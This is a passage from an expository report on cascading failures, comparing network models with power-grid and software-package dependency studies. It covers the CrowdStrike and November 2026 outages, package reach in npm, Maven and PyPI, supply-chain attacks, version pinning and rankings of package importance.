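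Buldyrev and colleagues also found that, for a given average number of links per node, a more uneven spread of links makes a single network more resistant to random failures but a pair of interdependent networks less resistant. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, and it fails when that node does.

This is the most alarming of the four models, partly because of its assumptions. Each node depends on exactly one partner, which depends on it in return and can never be replaced, and no node has a battery or a backup generator. Valdez and colleagues cite the Italian blackout of 2003 as a real case in which power and communication failures made each other worse, but they stress that models like these show which mechanisms are possible and don't give precise predictions for a particular system. They also note that, close to the tipping point, damage in the model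 grows very slowly for a while before the final collapse, so a small intervention during that stage might stop it.

### A test on power grids

Power grids are the standard example in this literature. *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack, 2010) examines how well the models work for them. The question had practical importance because studies based on links alone had used similar data but reached opposite conclusions about which parts of the American grid mattered most, and those studies had attracted the attention of government and the press.

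They used 40 areas of the eastern United States grid, with the locations deleted, and one standard test network. They removed up to ten nodes at a time, either at random or by a deliberate rule, and measured the damage in three ways. The first two, both based on links, were the average distance between nodes, as in Albert and colleagues' model, and "connectivity loss", the average share of generators that a node can no longer reach over working links. The third was the size of the blackout in a simulation that calculated how electricity would flow, disconnected overloaded lines, and repeated both steps until nothing was overloaded.

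Averaged over many simulations, all three measures showed that removing nodes deliberately generally does more harm than removing them at random, but the measures matched poorly in individual cases. The correlation between connectivity loss and blackout size was 0.477 over all simulations, so one accounts for about 23% of the variation in the other. For the separate ways of choosing nodes, the correlation ranged from 0.138 to 0.621. Connectivity loss roughly indicated the smallest blackout that might follow, but many disturbances that cut off less than 10% of the generators led to very large blackouts. The three measures also differed on which way of choosing nodes was the most harmful, so a planner who relied on the wrong measure would have protected the wrong nodes.

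The reason is that many link-based models move a failed node's load to its neighbours or to the next shortest route, whereas electricity divides among all the available paths at once. Under Ohm's and Kirchhoff's laws, more of it takes the paths that resist it less. If 90 megawatts flow between two points over two lines, and one line has twice the reactance (a kind of resistance to alternating current) of the other, they carry 30 and 60. If the line carrying 60 fails, the other has to carry all 90, even if it was built for 50. In a larger grid, a failure shifts the flow on lines everywhere, even distant ones, and a map of the links isn't enough to work out these shifts. Hines and colleagues give a small example in which a node fails and its load moves to two nodes that were not its neighbours, while one of its actual neighbours ends up with no current at all.

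Their own simulation also simplifies a great deal. It uses a linear approximation of the power equations and a crude version of what grid operators do in an emergency, so its blackouts only approximate real ones. But it includes the laws that determine where current flows, and leaving those out is a much bigger simplification.

### Which model fits software packages

Link-based models suit package dependencies better than power lines, because nothing flows through a package on its way to somewhere else. The links record which packages depend on which others, and a cascade model needs exactly that information.

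The threshold model with strict dependence is therefore the best fit for a package that disappears. *Tracing dependency networks* treats a package as failed if it can no longer be installed or rebuilt at fixed versions, and assumes that nobody repairs or replaces anything. Hafner and colleagues assumed much the same when they simulated failures in npm. Under this rule, a missing package breaks every package that depends on it, directly or through a chain, and the damage is the number of those packages, called its reach. The order of failures makes no difference, so the calculation is much simpler than for a power grid.

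The strict figure is a worst case. Real damage falls short of it because many projects accept a range of versions, some features are optional, companies keep copies of the packages they use, and people fix things. How far short depends on how easily components can be replaced, which manifests record only in part.

The other models fit packages badly. Counting the steps between two packages, as Albert and colleagues would, is a poor way to tell whether either will install, and a package with many routes to a missing dependency is no better off than one with a single route. But Albert and colleagues also warn that a network can withstand random failures and still be very fragile when somebody chooses the targets. That warning does apply to packages, because their dependencies are also concentrated on a small minority of them.

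Overload models don't fit packages either, because any number of packages can depend on the same one, but they do fit the services around packages. If one of several download servers fails, its traffic moves to the rest and may overload them. The model of two interdependent networks may likewise fit a registry and a cloud provider that each depend on the other to recover, but it fits packages less well because their dependencies run mostly one way.

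None of the four describes a compromise well, because in all of them a failed node has stopped doing its job. Strict dependence comes closest, since one malicious input is enough to do harm however many sound ones there are. Tolerance of failures can increase exposure to compromise, because a program that includes two interchangeable packages can survive the loss of either but also gives an attacker two ways in. Attackers can also spread compromises outside the dependency graph by using stolen publishing credentials.

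### Common-cause failures

Many components can fail together without failure spreading among them. In a common-cause failure, they fail because they share one supplier or flaw, so if one had survived, the others would still have failed. This distinguishes it from a cascade, in which saving an early victim also saves the ones after it.

The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 is the obvious example, but it's harder to classify than it seems. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a defective data file for Falcon, its program for detecting intrusions on company computers. Falcon runs in the innermost part of the Windows operating system, so the error crashed the whole computer, and many computers crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines.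 Technicians had to repair many of the affected computers by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals, banks and broadcasters lost some of their systems.

Among the computers, this was a common-cause failure. No computer crashed because another had, so disconnecting them from one another would not have helped. Redundancy helps only when the machines are unlikely to fail together, and spare machines running the same software didn't help here because a main server and its backup could receive the same file within the same hour. Some customers had chosen to stay a version behind as a precaution, but CrowdStrike sent these data files to every customer regardless of version.

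If the map also includes CrowdStrike's update service as a node, however, the same event looks like one component failing and taking millions of strict dependents with it. The event therefore counts as a common-cause failure only if the map omits the supplier, as most maps do. Hospital software did not list Falcon as a package dependency, so a graph of any registry would not have shown the risk. Some financial regulators now designate critical technology suppliers for this reason.

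The computer crashes also set off a cascade. Airlines with working planes had to cancel flights because they couldn't match crews to them, and one large US carrier took days to catch up. Sending the file to a few machines first, as CrowdStrike later promised to do, limits the common-cause failure, while manual procedures and spare crews limit the cascade.

### The outages of November 2026

In the CrowdStrike case, the shared cause was known within hours. Many people also suspected a shared cause behind a run of outages in mid-November 2026, but nobody has found one. The engineer Lorin Hochstein collected what was known at the time about nine of them in *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026). The causes below come mostly from his list, with later findings added.

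| Date | Organisation | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft 365 | Hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft began installing over the summer |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Bad installation of a router, together with a flaw in a fibre-optic line |
| 13 November | Workday (payroll software) | Services at a backup site unexpectedly wrote to live databases |
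| 13 November | Anthropic | No details found |
| 16 November | United Airlines | No details found |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug in its own hardware systems |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Patch for flaws in the programming language PHP |
| 17 November | Apple | Internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | No details found |

Sources disagree even on the date of the Microsoft outage. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) puts it on 11 November. According to EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026), Microsoft's preliminary review found that it started at 11:20 a.m. Eastern time on 12 November and lasted just under 24 hours.

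The FAA failure was a cascade inside one system. Hochstein reports that the agency's telecommunications network was receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds, and Scripps News' *Contractor reveals what triggered nationwide FAA ground stop* (2026) traced the flood to incompatible routers. As in Motter and Lai's model, the network had more traffic than it could carry. But the extra traffic came from faulty equipment, whereas in the model it is rerouted normal traffic, so a map of normal loads would not have predicted the overload. The failure also took two faults at once. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reported that the head of the FAA blamed the combination of the router and the fibre-optic line.

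The failure then spread to things that had no fault of their own. The ground stop lasted a little over four hours, but airlines cancelled 16,000 flights, according to Gulf News' *How a router installation in rural Arkansas brought US air travel to a standstill* (2026). JPMorgan's bug similarly delayed payments for people at other banks. These two chains are not connected to each other or to Microsoft's.

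The government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them, and the companies that commented said much the same. This doesn't rule out a connection, since three of the nine outages have no published explanation and Microsoft did not specify what its summer fix was for. But the available details point to different defects in different systems. News coverage may also account for some of the clustering, because a sign-in problem at a hotel chain became national news once Microsoft and the FAA had made headlines.

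One plausible shared influence on the outages is that organisations are hurrying to fix the large numbers of security flaws found by AI tools, which can break things. Hochstein notes reports that bank executives and the NSA had told Congress the outages were related to such repairs. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that after the PHP patches some systems did "not come back up", and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency itself had spoken only of scheduled routine maintenance.

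If hurried patching caused several of the outages, it would be a looser common cause than the CrowdStrike file, because each organisation would have made its own mistake in its own system and shared only the pressure to move quickly. By 18 November, the NSA outage was the only one of the nine that reporting had explicitly tied to patching.

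## Package reach: counting everything that depends on a package

Under strict dependence, the damage from losing a package equals its reach, which anyone with a copy of the registry's manifests can calculate. Reach would have shown how important left-pad was, unlike a count of the projects that list it.

### Reach and implicit trust

*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019), a study of npm's security, defines a package's reach as the set of all packages that depend on it, directly or transitively. The set excludes the package itself, and its size is the reach as a number. You can find the set by listing the packages that name the original package in their manifests, then the packages that name any of those, and continuing until no new ones turn up. Each package counts once, so if B and C both need A, and D needs both B and C, then A has a reach of three, even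 though two routes lead from D to A.

They pair this with the set of implicitly trusted packages, which is everything a given package depends on, directly or transitively. Reach counts the packages that would be harmed if the given package were compromised, whereas this set contains the packages whose compromise could harm it. "Trust" is a fair word because, when someone installed an npm package, each of its dependencies could run a script on that person's computer with that person's permissions, and JavaScript put no barrier between packages inside the same program.

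The two measures always have the same average across a whole registry. Every time one package depends on another, the pair adds one to the reach of the second and one to the trusted set of the first, so both totals count the same pairs. Zimmermann and colleagues illustrate why the average can mislead with two imaginary registries of six packages each:

- In one, five packages all depend on the sixth and on nothing else. The sixth has a reach of 5, and each of the others trusts one package.
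- In the other, one package depends on three others, and the largest reach of any package is also 3.

Both registries contain five pairs, so the average is 5/6, or 0.83, in each. An attacker who takes over one particular package in the first registry affects all the others, while no single takeover in the second affects more than three. In the second registry, however, users of one package are exposed to the compromise of three others instead of one. Anyone looking for critical components therefore needs to know the reach of each individual package.

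### npm in 2018

Zimmermann and colleagues downloaded the metadata of every release on npm up to April 2018. The data covered 676,539 packages, 5,386,239 releases and 4,543,473 dependencies between packages. They counted only regular dependencies, which npm installs automatically, and left out the tools that only a package's own developers need.

The average package had 1.3 direct dependencies in 2011 and 2.8 in 2018. That small rise compounded down the dependency chain, and by 2018 installing an average package meant implicitly trusting about 80 others. Growth slowed around 2016, which other researchers had attributed to the left-pad incident. Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether the slowdown simply reflected the disappearance of Azer Koçulu's packages. The trend looked the same when they excluded his packages from every year, so developers probably did become more careful.

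The average package reached about 230 others. Each of the top five reached between 134,774 and 166,086, so any one of them could affect between a fifth and a quarter of the registry. About 24,500 packages reached at least ten others, compared with about 9,500 in 2015.

The averages of 80 and 230 should be equal by the researchers' own argument, but they were probably calculated over different sets of packages. The discrepancy matters little in practice, because an average is almost useless for describing such a lopsided distribution. Only about 20% of npm packages had any dependents, so the typical package had a reach of zero.

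Other researchers have found similar figures for the most far-reaching package. Using data from spring 2016, Kikas, Gousios and colleagues found in *Structure and Evolution of Package Dependency Networks* that JavaScript and Ruby each had at least one package whose removal could affect more than 30% of projects. The simulation by Hafner and colleagues gave 29.7% for npm in 2021. These figures can't be read as a trend because their denominators differ. Kikas and colleagues included applications from GitHub, Zimmermann and colleagues included every npm package, and Hafner and colleagues included only the connected part of npm. In all three studies, the worst single failure would affect between a quarter and a third of the packages or projects counted.

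This concentration also helps defenders, because checking a few packages protects many others. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated how many unchecked packages an average user would still have to trust if somebody vetted every new release of the most widely used ones. Vetting 300 packages would halve the number, vetting 1,500 would cut it to a tenth, and vetting 4,000 would cut it to a twenty-fifth. This would take considerable work, since one new release of each of the 400 most popular packages added up to more than 100,000 changed lines of code. Zimmermann and colleagues made a similar calculation for the accounts that publish packages and found even greater concentration.

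### The packages that attackers chose

Zimmermann and colleagues used the 2018 event-stream attack to check whether attackers target the packages with the greatest reach. The attacker had persuaded the package's owner to grant publishing rights and then removed the owner, becoming the only person who could release new versions. On 1 April 2018, some months before the attack was discovered, event-stream had a reach of 5,466, and 1,165 other packages had a reach at least as large.

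That places event-stream in the top 0.2% of the registry, so it was not an obscure target. But each of the top five packages reached 25 to 30 times as many others, and protecting the thousand npm packages with the greatest reach would have left event-stream out.

In a second attack, in July 2018, an attacker used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of eslint-scope, which tried to send files from the user's computer to a remote server. Most projects that install eslint-scope list it as a development dependency, because it belongs to a tool that developers use to check their own code. The standard measure ignores development dependencies, so a different count is needed. When Zimmermann and colleagues added direct development dependencies, eslint-scope had a reach of more than 100,000, and 347 packages had a higher reach.

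They concluded that similar or worse attacks were likely to succeed in future. Two cases can't show how attackers choose, but neither attacker compromised the package with the greatest reach, and there are good reasons why an attacker might not. Reach measures how much an attacker would gain from compromising a package, not how hard it would be to compromise. The event-stream attacker found an owner willing to hand the package over and wanted cryptocurrency, so which programs installed the package mattered more than how many did. *Pinning Is Futile* cites two reviews of past supply chain attacks and reports that they show no noticeable statistical pattern in the targets.

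### Java in 2024

The npm figures are from 2018, and the registry has since grown several times over. More recent studies also cover other registries, but none repeats the same measurement.

Ogenrwot, Businge and Arifuzzaman (2025), in *Structural and Connectivity Patterns in the Maven Central Software Dependency Network*, started from a snapshot of the main Java registry dated 30 August 2024. It had about 15 million points, representing more than 600,000 libraries and more than 14 million releases. To make the analysis manageable, they took the 5,000 libraries with the most incoming dependencies and followed the links outward for two steps, which gave 1,397,519 points and 20.9 million links. Because the points include releases as well as libraries, a library with 50 releases appears 51 times, and the total isn't comparable with npm's 676,539 packages.

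They found the familiar pattern of a few hubs with an enormous number of links and a large majority of points with very few, and that 99.81% of the points are connected to each other, ignoring the direction of the links. From this they concluded that a flaw in a hub could have widespread, cascading effects.

The hubs are real, but the sample can't support much more. Starting from the 5,000 best-connected libraries and working outward will almost inevitably produce one big connected piece. Ogenrwot and colleagues argue that their sampling introduced little bias because 99.81% of the points are in one piece, but that percentage comes from the sample itself. The ten libraries they list as having the fewest dependents each had more than 2,700 incoming links, so the starting points plainly didn't include ordinary libraries.

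Packages can also be connected without having a large reach. For example, two packages that both need a third are connected through it, but neither can harm the other. When the researchers followed the direction of the links, the largest group in which every point can get to every other had 208,270 points, or about 15% of the sample. The graph probably exaggerates how far a failure would spread within this group. It implies that a failure anywhere would spread to the whole group, but it joins together all the releases of a library, including old and new ones that no project would install at the same time. The researchers didn't calculate the reach of individual libraries, but ranked them by other scores, including PageRank, which can give a quite different order.

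### Ten registries compared

Arafat measured the reverse relationship, how many packages a project trusts without having chosen them. For each project in his ten-registry sample, he calculated an "amplification factor" by dividing the number of indirect dependencies by the number of direct ones, counting zero direct dependencies as one. A factor of 10 means that each package the developers chose brought in ten more on average.

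| Registry | Average packages installed | Mean amplification | Median amplification | Projects at 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java) | 80.3 | 24.70 | 4.00 | 28% |
| Go Modules (Go) | 34.9 | 4.48 | 1.67 | 6% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 83.7 | 4.32 | 0.96 | 12% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 16.8 | 4.32 | 2.00 | 14% |
| Pub (Dart) | 23.2 | 2.61 | 2.14 | 0% |
| NuGet (.NET) | 11.6 | 2.32 | 0.67 | 4% |
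| PyPI (Python) | 10.2 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Packagist (PHP) | 24.5 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 0% |
| crates.io (Rust) | 28.8 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0% |
| CocoaPods (Swift, Objective-C) | 1.2 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0% |

Java has far higher amplification than npm, although many developers assume npm is the worst case because it splits software into tiny packages. Java's mean of 24.70 overstates the difference for most projects, because a few extreme projects raise it, including one that reached 198.5. The median Java project has an amplification of 4. With only 50 projects per registry, the true Java mean could plausibly be anywhere from 11.8 to 40.9.

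Java stands out more clearly in how poorly the number of direct dependencies predicts the number of indirect ones. In PyPI, projects with more direct dependencies usually have more indirect ones too (the rank correlation is 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match). The correlation is 0.40 in npm and 0.20 in Maven, and the Maven figure is hard to tell from no relationship in a sample of this size. A Java project with few direct dependencies may still install hundreds of packages.

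Arafat also estimates how many projects a flawed package would affect by multiplying its number of direct dependents by the registry's mean amplification, and so suggests that a vulnerable Java package could affect over 24 times as many projects as depend on it directly. This doesn't follow, because amplification describes what projects pull in, while a package's reach depends on which projects pull it in. The two imaginary six-package registries show how much amplification and reach can differ even when the averages match. One real package might have a thousand direct dependents and no indirect ones, while another has a single direct dependent that 100,000 other packages rely on.

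### How widely flaws spread in npm

The study of inherited flaws by Robinson and colleagues comes closest to updating the npm results. They drew 1.5 million package names at random from about 3.9 million and dropped roughly 400,000 that were no longer available or only placeholders. They used a Google service to get the full dependency tree of each remaining package, with version numbers, and checked every version in it against public lists of known flaws. In effect, they measured each flaw's reach as the number of sampled packages that would install a version containing it.

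A few flaws affect a very large number of packages. The roughly 1,500 flaws found appeared 2.15 million times among the packages' dependencies. Five of them accounted for 20% of those appearances, and 23 accounted for half. The most widespread flaw affected 24,882 packages.

It would be natural to conclude that fixing 23 flaws would solve half the problem, but most affected packages have several flaws at once, about nine appearances each on average. Robinson and colleagues worked out what would happen if the most common flaws disappeared:

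- Removing the top five would eliminate 21% of the appearances and help 42% of the affected packages, but only 8.5% would then have no known flaws left.
- Removing the top 20 would eliminate 47% of them and leave 16% of the packages clean.
- Removing the top 200 would eliminate 93% and leave 74% clean.

The reaches of two packages also overlap, often heavily, so adding them together overstates how much software a defender would protect by securing both.

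They also write that each affected package influences 3.6 others on average. They got this number by dividing 50% by 13.9%, because 13.9% of the packages affected by the top 20 flaws account for half of what they call network coverage. The ratio measures how concentrated that coverage is, not how many other packages a flaw in one package typically spreads to.

Zimmermann and colleagues reported that 30 to 40% of npm packages relied on code with a known, unpatched flaw for most of the period they studied, whereas Robinson and colleagues found 21.6%. The lower figure isn't good evidence of improvement, because the earlier study counted every package with a dependency path to a flawed one, regardless of version, while the later one counted only packages whose installed versions had a flaw.

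### Dependencies that never run

A manifest lists what a package installs, some of which a program may never use. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that their method can overcount for this reason. Running the packages to see which code they use would be more precise, but impractical for a registry the size of npm. The overcounting could be large. According to Arafat, an earlier study found unused dependencies in 75% of Maven packages.

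Reach probably overstates the harm from accidental flaws by a good deal, and the harm from compromises by much less. An accidental flaw in code that never runs may do no harm, but a package that an attacker has taken over can do harm just by being installed. The malicious version of eslint-scope, for example, ran during installation, before any program had called it.

### Version rules decide who is hit

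Basic reach treats all versions of a package the same. Mahon and colleagues show how much this hides by counting PyPI packages that accept only flawed versions of some dependency ("guaranteed exposures") as well as those that accept both flawed and sound versions ("potential exposures").

Of the packages examined, 1.2% had guaranteed exposures to the flaws checked, and another 37% (141,044 packages) had potential ones. The exposed share of the registry is therefore about 1% if only guaranteed exposures count and 38% if potential ones count too. The smaller figure is usually closer to the truth for someone installing a package on a new machine, because the installer normally takes the newest version that fits, which will often contain the fix. If a machine already has the flawed version, Python's installer leaves it in place as long as it meets the requirement.

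A malicious release reverses this because it is normally the newest version. Packages that accept a range of versions will receive it on their next installation, while those that require an old flawed version won't. The 141,044 packages that are mostly safe from an old flaw would be the first to receive a new attack, though a package's reach would be identical in both cases.

### Software that no registry can see

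Kikas and colleagues distinguish packages, which developers publish for others to reuse, from applications, which use packages but don't become dependencies themselves. A bank's payment system, for example, is an application that appears in no registry, so it isn't counted in the reach of the packages it uses. For this reason, Kikas and colleagues added applications from GitHub to their graph, but only those whose code is public.

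Package reach leaves out applications, which is a serious problem for anyone deciding what to protect, because the harm happens in applications. A library with a reach of zero could be running in thousands of companies. Another package might have a reach of several thousand only because one developer published thousands of small packages that use it and that nobody installs.

Weighting each package by its downloads helps somewhat. *Pinning Is Futile* does this with a measure called impact:

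impact(a) = (downloads of all packages that a malicious release of a would reach) / (downloads of all packages)

In an example from the study, a compromised package reaches six others, which together have about 1.02 million of the registry's 1.11 million downloads, so its impact is 0.92. Weighting by downloads keeps thousands of unused packages from inflating the result. But download counts don't distinguish a company that downloads a package once and runs it on 10,000 machines from a hobbyist who downloads it once and deletes it, and the researchers warn that npm's download data can be noisy and inconsistent.

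### Log4Shell

All of these difficulties arose together in December 2021, when the public learned of a critical flaw called Log4Shell. The flaw was in log4j, a free Java library that programs use to record what they are doing. It affected millions of systems worldwide, according to Ogenrwot and colleagues, and many of the affected projects had never listed log4j as a dependency but had included another library that needed it.

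A count of direct dependents would have missed projects that depended on log4j only indirectly, while reach includes any that were themselves published packages. But the entire Java registry held only a little over 600,000 libraries even in 2024, so most of the millions of affected systems must have been machines running applications, which reach doesn't count. Some of those applications also carried a copy of log4j inside their own files, where the companies running them might not have known to look.

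Version rules also slowed the repair of log4j. *Pinning Is Futile* notes that Java projects pin their dependencies extensively, so not every affected project received the repaired version automatically. A project that got log4j through a chain of pinned dependencies had to wait for each package in the chain to update, or its developers had to notice the problem and override the version themselves. If an attacker had instead published a malicious version of log4j, the same pinning would have slowed the attack. Log4j would have had the same reach in both situations, but most of the projects that suffered from the flaw might have escaped the attack.

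Unused dependencies probably reduced exposure to the log4j flaw less than usual, since programs that include a logging library generally write logs with it. Log4j would have looked unimportant to anyone asking what would happen if it vanished, because programs can run without keeping a log and Java has other logging libraries. Its reach was a better warning, but no one could have used it to tell which of the libraries with similar reach had the serious flaw.

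### Whether pinning limits the spread

Pinning a single project's direct dependencies does little to keep malicious updates out. *Pinning Is Futile* measured the effect on 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub projects that use npm. The researchers worked out what npm would have installed for each one on five dates in the year to September 2023, first unchanged and then with every direct dependency pinned. They measured exposure by counting the floating links in each project's full dependency graph, because a malicious release could arrive automatically through any of them.

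Pinning barely reduced the average number of floating links, from 432 to 428. The typical GitHub project in the sample had 11 direct dependencies and 150 transitive ones, and its developers can pin only the direct ones. The pinned copies averaged 2.7 dependencies with known flaws, compared with 2.1 for the originals, assuming nobody updated a pinned version by hand during the year.

The effect of pinning depends on a project's size. A statistical model fitted to the results implies that pinning removes roughly 17% of the floating links in a graph of 50 packages and adds about 6% in a graph of 1,000. The break-even point is 498 packages, and 26% of the GitHub projects were at least that large. Pinning can add floating links because it makes version conflicts more common. When two parts of a project require incompatible versions of the same package, npm installs both, and each copy can bring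 further dependencies of its own.

An application's developers have a better option in a lock file, which records the exact version of every package in the graph, including transitive ones. Of the GitHub projects, 44% had one. But npm ignores the lock file of a package installed as a dependency, so a lock file protects only the application that has it.

The researchers also asked whether a small number of packages could protect everyone else. They simulated this on a map of npm from September 2023 with 1,566,434 packages. In the simulation, an attacker compromises a package picked at random from the 1,000 with the greatest impact. With no defence, this affects 1.93% of npm's downloads on average, which would be over 200 million a day at the 2024 rate of 12 billion. If the maintainers of 20 chosen packages pinned their direct dependencies and reviewed every update before accepting it, the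 average damage would fall by 12%. With 100 such packages, it would fall by 30%. If npm also let packages pass their lock files on to their dependents, which it doesn't, the reductions would be 51% and 76%.

These are best cases because the simulated maintainers review every update immediately and never miss a malicious one, and the attacker doesn't switch targets in response to the defence. The results were broadly the same when the researchers simulated an attacker who chose at random among actively maintained packages and one who preferred packages with very few maintainers. They had no data on private applications, so the results leave out damage there except where it shows up in downloads.

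The choice of which packages to defend made a large difference. The researchers compared five rules, including picking the most downloaded packages and those with the most direct dependencies. The best rule favoured packages that are heavily downloaded and also lie on many of the routes between other packages.

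## Why different measures of importance give different lists

The rule that worked best in that npm simulation was judged by a measure that weighted each package in proportion to its downloads. A different definition of importance would have picked out different packages. People choosing which packages to fund or guard usually rely on one of three numbers: how often a package is downloaded, a score for its position in the dependency graph, or a model's estimate of how far a change to it would spread.

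*Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*, by Alexandros Tsakpinis, Emil Schwenger and Alexander Pretschner, collected all three measures for 718,750 PyPI packages in February 2026. The rankings by downloads and by PageRank, the score for position, were quite different. Their rank correlation was 0.31, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

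### Downloads

A download count is the number of times a registry's servers sent a file. PyPI doesn't show this number on its own pages, and the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* explains why. The installer keeps copies of files it has already fetched, so someone who installs the same package in ten projects may be counted only once. Some organisations run mirrors, which are copies of the registry for their own users. A mirror may fetch a file once and pass it to thousands of people, or fetch every file when its users need hardly any of them.

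PyPI, the Python package registry, took down its download counts in 2013. The announcement, *PyPI Download Counts* on Python's Distutils mailing list, attributed about a quarter of all downloads to one known mirroring script. According to PyPI Stats, a website that still publishes the numbers, mirrors probably make the counts understate the use of common packages and overstate the use of rare ones.

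In the 2025 talk *PyPI in the face*, Estève examined download counts for a popular machine-learning library that he helps develop. In May 2025, PyPI recorded 102 million downloads of it but only 87 million of a package that every new installation of the library needs. The required package should have more downloads than the library, as it does at another distributor of Python software. One possible explanation is that the installer sometimes downloads many versions of a package while it looks for a compatible one. The library's most downloaded release in 2025 was more than three years old. On the day he checked, more than half of the downloads came from machines running one cloud company's version of Linux.

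In *showing our work*, Nesbitt (2026), who runs ecosyste.ms, a public index of more than 14 million packages, says he thinks download counts mostly reflect machines that automatically rebuild and test software. Estève found that only 10 to 15% of his library's downloads carried the label that identifies such machines. This is weak evidence against Nesbitt's view, because the label depends on a setting that other automated jobs may not have, and Estève's best guess is that automated cloud work accounts for much of the rest.

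Automation makes downloads a poor measure of popularity, but it is less of a problem when assessing the risk of a compromise, because a machine that reinstalls a package unattended every night could well be the first to run a malicious release. Machines that keep fetching the same old version, as many of Estève's evidently do, are the exception, and a single download total doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

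A count of the packages that declare a dependency on a given package is much easier to reproduce. *On the Diversity of Software Package Popularity Metrics* (2019) compared npm's own figures for direct dependents with those of an outside index and found a correlation of 0.99. Nesbitt prefers dependents because the number falls when developers move away from a package, whereas a GitHub star given years ago usually remains.

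### PageRank

Google's founders devised PageRank to rank web pages. Wang (2026), in *Defending the Core*, gives the version that applies to packages:

PR(v) = (1 − d) / N + d × Σ PR(u) / L(u)

where

- PR(v) is the score of package v;
- N is the number of packages in the graph;
- the sum runs over every package u that depends directly on v;
- L(u) is the number of packages that u depends on directly;
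- d is the damping factor, normally 0.85.

Each package's score comes from a random walk through the graph. Each step follows one of the current package's dependencies with probability 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a package picked at random. A package's score is roughly the share of time the walk spends there. It rises with the number of packages that depend on it, and rises further if those packages have high scores.

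Dividing by L(u) suits the web better than software. A link from a page that links to a hundred others is only a weak recommendation, but a program that needs ten packages needs all ten. Suppose that ten packages depend only on X, and ten others each depend on Y and nine more packages. If nothing depends on these twenty packages and each has a score of 1, X scores 1 + 0.85 × 10 = 9.5, while Y scores 1 + 0.85 × 10 / 10 = 1.85. PageRank therefore scores X about five times as high as Y, although losing either would break ten packages.

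Damping also makes distant dependents count for less. Each further step along a chain multiplies a package's contribution by 0.85, whereas under strict dependence a missing package breaks everything above it, however far away. Discounting distant dependents may be reasonable, because the damage to them is often smaller in practice, but the 0.85 figure comes from web search rather than from how software fails.

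PageRank and counts of dependents use only the links between packages, not the code inside them. *Hidden Amplifiers* (Podder, Gonzalez Arellano and Ray, 2026) combines the dependency graph with an analysis of the code. In a feasibility test on ten packages, ranking by links alone found fewer known flaws than rankings that also used the code. Ten packages are too few to show how large the difference is across a registry. The test also covered only where flaws are, not how much harm they would do.

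### A model of maintenance

Tsakpinis and colleagues modeled what happens when someone starts or stops maintaining a package, to find which packages most deserve support. They measured maintenance with the "Maintained" check from Scorecard, a set of automated tests run by the Open Source Security Foundation. The check scores each project from 0 to 10 based on activity in its code repository over the past 90 days.

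The model starts with each package and adds up the scores of everything it installs, itself included. It then adds those totals across the whole registry. A package's own score therefore enters the grand total once for itself and once for every package that depends on it, so changing the score moves the total by

impact = change in score × number of packages that rely on it (itself included).

Suppose a package has a score of 4 and 999 direct or transitive dependents, which makes 1,000 packages including itself. Raising its score to 10 has an impact of 6 × 1,000 = 6,000, and letting it fall to 0 has an impact of −4 × 1,000 = −4,000. The study computes both impacts for every package, under what it calls the improvement and regression scenarios. A package's share is its impact divided by the total for all packages.

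The researchers then took packages from the top of each ranking until they had 80% of the improvement impact and 80% of the regression impact, and merged the two lists. The merged list contained 730 packages, or 0.10% of PyPI, and accounted for 80.01% of the improvement impact and 82.15% of the regression impact.

The merged list combines two lists with little in common. Nesbitt, who reran the model, puts the regression part at 204 packages. The packages that the regression ranking added contributed almost nothing to the improvement total, so they must already have scored at or near 10. The rest of the list is packages with many dependents and little recent activity. The same model and data would therefore give nearly separate lists to a funder who wants to repair neglected packages and one who wants to keep healthy packages healthy.

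To check that the selection wasn't luck, the study drew 10,000 random sets of 730 packages, and none scored close to the selected set. This is a weak test because the selected set was chosen to maximise the same quantity the test measured, and most packages in a registry have few or no dependents, so random sets were bound to do badly.

### What the addition does to the result

The model is linear and additive, so impact grows in proportion to the change in score and the impacts of different packages add together. Its designers call it a baseline and chose it because it is easy to follow and doesn't require untested weights. Those are reasonable grounds, but several features of the result come from this choice.

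The model counts all dependents equally, whether they are direct or ten steps away, and whether they are heavily used or haven't been installed for years. The graph also includes optional dependencies. In the model, one extra point for a package with 100,000 dependents has the same impact as ten extra points for a package with 10,000, although taking a project from no upkeep to full upkeep probably does more good than adding a little to one that is already well maintained.

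Adding up the impact also counts the same beneficiary many times. A program that relies on 40 of the 730 packages enters the total 40 times, so 80% of the impact doesn't mean that 80% of PyPI would be better off. Robinson and colleagues found a similar gap when they worked out what removing npm's most common flaws would achieve. The model also doesn't account for weakest links. If a program needs 40 packages and one is neglected, its total is still high, even though an attacker may need only the neglected one.

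The model also measures the effect of a change in maintenance, whereas an attacker who takes over a package does the same harm whether its maintenance score was 0 or 10. A package that scores 10 has no improvement impact, however many others rely on it, and one that scores 0 has no regression impact, because its score can't fall further. The absolute values of a package's two impacts always add up to ten times the number of packages that rely on it. The maintenance score cancels out, so anyone interested only in takeovers is left with a count of the packages that rely on each one.

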